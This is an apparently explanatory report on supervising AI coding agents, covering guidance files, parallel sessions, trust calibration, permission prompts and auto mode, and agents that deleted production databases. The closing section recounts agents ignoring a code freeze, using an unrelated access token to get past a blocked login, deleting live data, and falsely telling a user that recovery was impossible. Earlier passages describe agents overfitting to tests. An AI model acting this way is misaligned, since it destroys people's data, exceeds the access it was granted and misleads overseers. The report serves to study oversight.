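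An acceptance test can also mislead. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* reports that the agent tended to look for the smallest patch that satisfied the current tests. Given one example, it often wrote code that fitted that example and little else. When it had to tell variables from theorems in a specialised language, it resorted to rules such as treating any word of fewer than three letters as a variable. In the export task, the developer could guard against this by leaving a second month's figures out of the request and using them to check the agent's work during Review.

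### Instructions that outlast the task

Update Assets is meant to save developers from explaining the same thing, such as how refunds work, in every request. The asset is usually a guidance file such as AGENTS.md. One Reddit user keeps a separate file of the agent's past mistakes, with a standing instruction to add new ones.

Experiments have found that guidance files have little effect on whether the agent succeeds. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, with and without guidance files, on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written their own files. Model-generated files lowered success by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4%, but chance could explain all three differences. The generated files also raised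 costs by 20–23%, because the agents searched more, ran more tests and took more steps.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. The experiment could rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, but not a smaller one. The agents mostly failed at designing features and connecting them correctly to the existing code, and facts about the project would not have helped with that.

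The agents did follow the files. They used one Python package manager 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never when it did not. General descriptions of the project did not help them find the relevant files any faster. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only specific instructions that the project does not already contain. This would allow the line about refunds but rule out a description of the folders.

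Both experiments measured whether the resulting code passed tests, but supervision has other purposes too. A guidance file may spare a developer from repeating the same correction about style without changing any test result. For the smaller projects, Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model write a detailed description of each task, including precise specifications. This makes the test fair, but it also supplies much of the information that a guidance file might otherwise add.

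Developers disagree about how reliably agents follow these files over a long session. The researcher in *Two Weeks* wrote careful ones, including lists of things to avoid, and still had to repeat parts of them in the chat. In the experiments, agents typically finished within about 60 steps, so instructions had less time to lose their influence. A Reddit user in Park and colleagues' sample reported that written guidance has less influence as the model's context fills up with other material, and preferred hooks. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a set point, whatever the model does. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test after every edit and returns any failure before the agent can build further changes on the mistake.

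### Several agents at once

While one agent works, a developer can start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research group who regularly did this, usually because they were idle while waiting. They most commonly ran three sessions at once. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort, and one could not remember what they had told the agent in another window.

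Their habits resemble the seven stages, with extra work to keep the sessions apart. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's code, and some gave each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the same project. One participant who misjudged the division found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Many kept written notes of what each agent had done and decided. They also had to notice when an agent needed them, and they most often missed errors and requests for clarification. Instructing agents to stop and ask can therefore waste time when several are running, because an agent that stops may sit idle until somebody looks.

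How many agents one person can supervise depends on the person and the setup, and it has changed quickly. Willison was at first sceptical of running several agents at once because he could review code only so fast, but he had begun doing so by October 2025 (*Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, 2025). In March 2026, the software developer Rémy Duthu limited himself to two agents because he thought he couldn't manage a third. By June he sometimes ran a dozen and felt less harried, and his bottleneck had shifted from writing code to reviewing it (*How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, 2026).

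Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks agents can work on in parallel, logs each session and shows which agent is waiting for an answer. In their test, 16 developers each spent 20 minutes on a set of small tasks with the tool and 20 minutes on another set without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. They also did not have to review or merge code, so the 63% excludes the stage that Willison and Duthu both describe as the bottleneck.

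## How well does developers' trust match what agents can do?

A developer running several agents can't check everything they produce and must accept some of it on trust. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on an agent matches the agent's reliability on the task. It is hard to observe because what developers say about agents, how they use them and how well the agents perform are separate matters.

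Stated trust is how much a developer says they trust an agent, for instance in a survey. Reliance is behaviour, such as merging a change without reading it. Reliability is how often the agent gets a given kind of task right. A developer may distrust an agent and still merge its work unread because a release is due that afternoon. Baltes and colleagues therefore warn against using acceptance of an agent's code as a sufficient measure of trust. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) summarises their work.

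*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) recounts that the automation researchers Lee and See treated both too much and too little reliance as problems. A developer who relies on an agent too much lets errors into the product, while one who relies on it too little spends time checking good work or doing by hand what the agent could have done.

### Right on average, wrong on each kind of task

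The same person can make both mistakes. Suppose a developer gives an agent 20 jobs writing tests and 20 jobs changing how a sales program handles refunds. A careful check takes 10 minutes and catches any fault. A missed fault adds an hour of work later. Checking is worthwhile when the agent fails on more than one job in six, because a one-in-six chance of losing 60 minutes is an average loss of 10 minutes.

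| | Writing tests | Changing refund rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the developer expects | 70% | 90% |
| Actual success rate | 95% | 65% |
| What the developer does | Checks all 20 | Checks none |
| Time this costs | 200 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Time the opposite habit would cost | 60 minutes | 200 minutes |

Both habits make sense given what the developer expects, but swapping them would cut the total time from 620 minutes to 260. The developer's average expectation, 80%, equals the agent's average success rate, so the developer would appear perfectly calibrated in a survey whose only question was "How often does the agent get things right?"

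Success rates in real work vary at least this much. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs and 79% of those that involved monitoring them, so a researcher who expected agents to launch runs as well as they monitor them would rely on them far too much. Success rates also rise quickly, so an accurate estimate can become too pessimistic within months.

How much a developer should check also depends on how much harm a fault would do. If a faulty test wasted ten hours instead of one, the developer should check every test even at a 95% success rate. Developers seem to take this into account. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would lead them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned more reliable work, but 35% mentioned being able to see what the agent was doing and why, and 19% mentioned limiting the damage from mistakes, for example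 by making changes easy to undo.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how reliance on Claude Code changes with experience among people who opened accounts after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

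Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good supervision requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every step. That may be right, but the study did not measure how many mistakes either group caught or missed, so it cannot show whether the experienced users' way of supervising is better.

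Settings could explain part of both increases. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asked for approval before every file write and terminal command. Some new users may not have known how to change this, or may not have bothered to yet. Once they turned the prompts off, they had to interrupt the agent to stop an action instead of refusing a request. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if users objected to only as many actions as before.

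The most experienced users are also an unusual group. To reach 750 sessions between September and February, a person had to run about five a day, and most people who disliked the product had stopped by then. This selection could raise the auto-approval rate among experienced users even if nobody learned to trust the agent more. Suppose one new user in five auto-approves everything from the first day, the other four never do, and nobody changes their habits. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of those who do, double their share of new users.

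Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate per turn. If a new user's turns averaged five actions and an experienced user's averaged ten, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn would be 1% and 0.9% per action, slightly lower for the experienced user.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than to correct them. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Counting interruptions also leaves out objections to finished work, which Baumann and colleagues included in their count of about half of all prompts.

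More intervention is not always a good sign, either. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Wu and colleagues reported that developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. This finding concerns how demanding supervision felt rather than how often developers intervened, but it suggests that working hard at supervision does not guarantee understanding the result. The technology site The Decoder gave a plainer reading of Anthropic's figures, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

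Anthropic also argues that people use less autonomy than its models can handle, which would mean that they trust agents too little. It compares METR's estimate of a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of Claude Code turns, 99.9% of which lasted under about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs. A 50% time horizon also means that the agent would be expected to fail about half of the tasks of that difficulty, so it is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised.

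Auto-approval has since become even harder to interpret as a sign of trust, because a user who runs the agent without manual approval may just have kept the default settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that several subscription plans now default to auto mode, in which a classifier screens each action for danger in place of the user. Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts anyway.

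### Stated distrust and actual checking

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) states that 96% of respondents do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, called this a "verification gap" in its January 2026 press release. It surveyed 1,149 people in technology jobs in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year.

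Both percentages depend on where Sonar drew the line on a five-point scale. The 96% includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trust the code, even those who agreed somewhat. The 48% includes only those who "completely agree" that they always check, and about another quarter of respondents agreed somewhat. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. The survey does not support that, because developers who don't always check may still check most changes.

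It is also reasonable to distrust code in general and leave some of it unchecked. In the refund example, the best policy was to check one kind of work and not the other. The teams in Sonar's survey used AI for everything from prototypes (88%) to business-critical services (58%), and an unchecked prototype may do no harm. The headline figures don't separate prototypes from critical services. They also cover all AI-assisted code, not just code written by agents, and only 25% of respondents said their teams used agents regularly.

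Sixty-one percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. This result is more worrying for calibration because, if they're right, a quick look at the diff does little to help a developer decide which changes need a proper check.

Sonar profits when companies worry about unchecked AI code. Its report ends with a section on its product SonarQube, and elsewhere Sonar cites the survey to claim that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy such a tool may also test more thoroughly in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. This is a reason to check the full distributions of survey answers before accepting the headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false.

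Three-quarters of the survey's respondents agreed that AI reduces the time they spend on tedious or frustrating work, yet frequent and infrequent users both reported spending about a quarter of their week on such work. Frequent users may have started with more of it, or they may have replaced old chores with new ones, such as correcting the AI's code. They may also be wrong that AI saves them time.

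### Felt speed and measured speed

Researchers can test developers' beliefs about speed more directly, by comparing them with recorded times. Speed and reliability are different, since a dependable agent can still be slow to work with. But a developer who misjudges how much time an agent saves is likely to delegate the wrong tasks.

The best-known test is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which used tools from February to June 2025 that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had shortened the tasks by about 20%.

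Developers can make a mistake this large because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they have to compare their experience with an imagined alternative. Inexperience also played a part, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, and Willison notes that participants varied in how much they had used such tools before. The developers also wrote more code when they could use AI, which could have made them feel more productive. Kwa estimates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task.

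Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, described METR's attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
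| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that AI saved time. Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no change. More fundamentally, METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. If the tasks on which AI helps most are left out, the experiment will underestimate the time saved.

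Other problems made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who used agents often did something unrelated while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

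METR believes that the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, partly because developers expected it to help most there. The original trial called such expectations into question. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested them using the follow-up's data. Before each random assignment, developers had estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

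Developers' forecasts therefore seem to contain some information about where AI helps, though the evidence is thin. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying other approaches, partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no measure of uncertainty. AI can save an hour only on a task that takes more than an hour, so the result may just mean that AI helps more with long tasks. To correct roughly for the missing work, TFD assumed that half of all work was missing and that this half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a time saving of about 20%. The true figure could be higher if the missing tasks were unlike anything in the data, such as a job that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2.

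### Estimates without a control group

As experiments became harder to run, METR turned to records of ordinary work. One of its researchers had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven staff members had produced in January 2026. Dividing the estimated time by the time each person actually spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13.

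METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's estimates, but tended to be too high. Staff also used the agent for work they would not otherwise have done, including 3.5 of the 8 pull requests that one person reviewed. The figures also cover only work done with the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and spends the rest in meetings does 20 hours of work in 8, which is 2.5 times as much.

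The same staff gave lower estimates of their own savings than those based on the transcripts. The transcript-based estimates were probably too high, so the gap can't show that the staff had become too modest, even though it looks like the reverse of the 2025 result. The staff also worked at the organisation that had published that earlier finding.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, relying entirely on their self-assessments. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes people more likely to take on minor jobs. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even though the chart matters little to the project.

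Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result, though they may have overcorrected for it. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

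Self-reports from Anthropic's staff are higher still. Their median estimate in March 2026 was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Kwa approached the question through the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI did nothing for the other half. A standard economic model then raises each kind of output to the power of its share of time:

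overall gain = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which allows for wordier code and code that is barely useful. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and any help with work other than coding would raise the figure. By October, some Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

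In METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants could not choose their tasks. Everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using a randomly assigned model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had a model, nobody had to agree to work without AI, but the result also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without one.

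### What developers can judge about themselves

Of these studies, only the early-2025 trial compared people's estimates with an experimental measurement of the same thing in the same people, and METR knows of no other study that has. The 40-point gap comes only from 16 developers using tools that no longer represent current ones, so it can't be subtracted from 2026 survey results as a standard correction. No one has shown that experience has closed the gap.

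Broader evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show how large the gap is. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity reported more positive results than studies using objective measures. A Harvard study, described in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, found that at company level, agents increased the amount of code by 30% without a significant rise in completed work. Developers who say they are three times as fast may be accurately describing how quickly code appears but overestimating how much sooner the work is finished.

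Their comparisons between tasks deserve somewhat more weight, because the savings were larger on the tasks where they had expected them. Such comparisons are also more useful than an overall multiplier for deciding what to delegate. A developer can improve them by recording how often the agent's work needed correction on each kind of task. In the refund example, a few weeks of these records would have shown both mistakes.

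Developers' reluctance to give up AI is strong evidence that they value it, but they may value it for reasons other than speed. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, and some people turned down paid work in the follow-up trial to avoid working without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People may prefer a car because it is less tiring than walking, even when traffic makes it no faster, and developers may prefer using AI for the same reason.

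## Does asking for permission stop harmful actions?

Permission prompts stop some harmful actions, but in the largest test so far people approved about six of every seven dangerous commands they saw. An automated check blocked most of the same commands. People do better when they see few prompts and can tell what an action will do, but coding agents often ask many times a day and show only a line of code.

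### Harm that the diff doesn't show

The diff would not show that a test command had filled the company's live database with fake orders. It also would not show that an agent had deleted a folder outside the project, sent a file to another company's server, or shut down a machine.

A permission prompt comes early enough to prevent this kind of harm, but it usually shows the command and not its effect. Suppose the agent asks to run `reset_database`, a script that empties a database and fills it with sample orders. The prompt looks the same whether the project's settings point to a test database or to the one that customers use, where the script would delete their data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. Harm can also come from a sequence of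 steps. Reading the customer list and uploading a log are each routine, but an agent that does both could publish customers' addresses.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage. The user had let the agent act without asking permission in 80 reports, and the permission prompt gave the user too little information in 31, with some reports in both groups. In one of these 31, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever the script contains. Because every report describes damage, the counts can't show how often auto-approval leads to damage.

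### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who check an agent's code closely do not necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, ranging from internet access to destructive commands:

| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
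| Reviewed less of it carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident, or a concerning practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The six-point gap between careful and less careful code reviewers is small and could be due to chance. The gap between people who knew of incidents and people who didn't is much larger, and is in the opposite direction from what one might hope.

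This gap does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. People who use agents heavily hear more about incidents and also face more prompts, which could explain the gap. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the odds of approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high among those who knew of incidents. But they did not measure how many prompts each person received, which may differ tenfold between two people who both use agents daily. The survey also took place at one point in time, so some respondents may have learned about incidents only after their habits had formed. Others may have learned about them from their own agent.

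Approving without close review can also be sensible, since a developer who has seen the test command a hundred times has little reason to study it again. It is harder to excuse letting agents read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look, which 21% often did. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about several dangerous types, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did, so most of the others would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

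For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. One interviewee who read every request called it exhausting. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

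People pay less attention to each approval request as requests pile up, which is usually called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because a person who keeps clicking "yes" may just be tired.

Fatigue would do little harm if people still noticed the requests that mattered, and 77% say they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

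### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether asking for permission stops harmful actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the experiment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check used in auto mode.

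The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining two cells:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
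| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the check, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but people were worst at this. They stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. Commands that were hard for the check to recognise seem to have been hard for people too.

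People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Some of that decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approved everything quickly would have got there sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt's timing was randomized. Fatigue within the session also can't explain the low starting rate, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood what they were reading.

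*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that asking a reviewer for permission more often can make the outcome less safe if the reviewer gets tired. The rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough illustration. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly. If it asks about all 500, one dangerous action falls among the first 50 prompts, where the developer has a 17% chance of stopping it, and the other nine come later, where the chance is about 5% each. The developer stops 0.6 of them on average. If a filter instead picks out 20 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, all 8 fall within the first 50 prompts and the developer stops 1.4 on average. The developer stops more than twice as many dangerous actions with one twenty-fifth as many prompts, but most dangerous actions still get through.

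### Rejected commands and rejected plans

In everyday use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. Anthropic thinks the difference suggests that people read plans but approve commands without much scrutiny.

The 3% alone is weak evidence for this, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1%, so rejecting 3% would be on the strict side. Developers also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another library, and a plan gives them many more things to disagree with. The comparison does show that users are willing to say no. A plan is written in sentences, arrives once per task and concerns a decision the developer cares about, whereas a typical prompt shows a raw command in the middle of other work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security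 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that such one-line commands make up most of the approval prompts in commercial agents and give the user the least information.

Many users no longer see permission prompts for whole classes of action. In June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had standing rules that approved almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

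### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic designed the experiment, owns the check and was about to make it the default. It also benefits when people leave agents running for longer. It has not published the list of commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously dangerous they were or whether they happened to be easy for the check to catch.

The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they couldn't lose anything they valued and couldn't know which folders held someone's only copy of a file. A developer at work might recognise the address of the company's live database in a command and refuse it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. How far these influences cancel out is unknown, but they would have to be very large to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

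The researchers swapped in commands from outside, which may have made the check look more effective than it would be against an agent's real mistakes. The check assesses whether the user asked for an action, and the swapped-in commands probably had little to do with the tester's task. Real mistakes tend to arise from the task, as when an agent asked to tidy up deletes too much.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on mistakes of that kind. The check, a second model, skips routine actions such as edits to the project's own files. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reviews them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. When the check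 blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions manually again.

The same check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a member of staff wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An attentive developer has an advantage over the check because they know what they meant by their own request.

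Anthropic concedes that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and it repeated in August that users should review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives reason to doubt that users will review these changes carefully if the request is their sixtieth prompt of the day. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

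### An independent comparison

People did much better in an experiment unconnected to Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action themselves, some had a model review the actions, and some set rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could take freely, had to ask about or could never take.

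Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven excessive actions, the model blocked about 54%, and participants who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The gap between people and the model is small enough to be due to chance, but it is very different from the gap Anthropic found.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and the prompts described each action in plain language. They had also just practised judging examples. A developer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, and when one appears, it will look much like the harmless ones. Yan also tested a different system from Anthropic's, with different actions to judge. The results can't be compared directly, but together the two experiments suggest that human review works better when requests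 are rare and easy to read.

The rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at a prompt. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them at the prompt, and rules allowed the other 15.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, caused by an action the user had not explicitly requested. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

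These rates apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. About 6 manual sessions and 7 automatic sessions would then include serious harm, so automatic mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. This could happen if, for instance, the safety systems also flag sessions in which the check blocks an attempt, because that would add many harmless sessions to the automatic group. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

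Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Many users had standing approvals, so a person may not have read every command in a manual session. The figures are compatible with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is better evidence, despite its flaws, because it gave both reviewers the same commands.

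### Three deleted databases

Telling an agent to ask for permission does not force it to ask, as the best-known case of an agent damaging a live system shows. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the apps its users build. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze in which Lemkin had forbidden all changes.

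The agent had direct access to the live database. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later wrote that it had never imagined the app's preview and live versions would share a database. The company also counted eleven warnings in capital letters that the agent ignored. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing outside the model enforced it. Lemkin learned of the deletion afterwards.

The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. It also said that it had panicked. Models write such explanations when asked, so this one is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced a separation between development and live databases. Replit now documents that separation, and its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes saved states that include connected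 databases as well as code.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev saw what his coding agent was about to do and let it go ahead. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he was using Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems to match a written description and keeps a record of what it has built. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put the website in the same setup as DataTalks.Club, a platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart.

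Grigorev's Terraform record was still on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again as if nothing existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new components and stopped it. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old record across. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then said it would remove the duplicates through Terraform because that would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and did not intervene. The command deleted everything in the record, including the database and its automatic backups.

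A permission prompt would have shown Grigorev a command whose purpose he had already read and accepted. It would not have shown which record Terraform would use, which was what he needed to know. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself, and Fortune (2026) likewise traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. He now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

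Two months later, an agent deleted a database without first showing anyone what it was going to do. Crane describes the incident from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. His company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of that software when a login problem blocked it. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

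The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered the data. Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster.

Neither side disputes that the token gave access to the whole account, but they disagree about why. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he admits Railway's design did not make the choice obvious. Crane also blames Cursor, whose safeguards and written rules against destructive commands did not stop the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted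 company's entire database* found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

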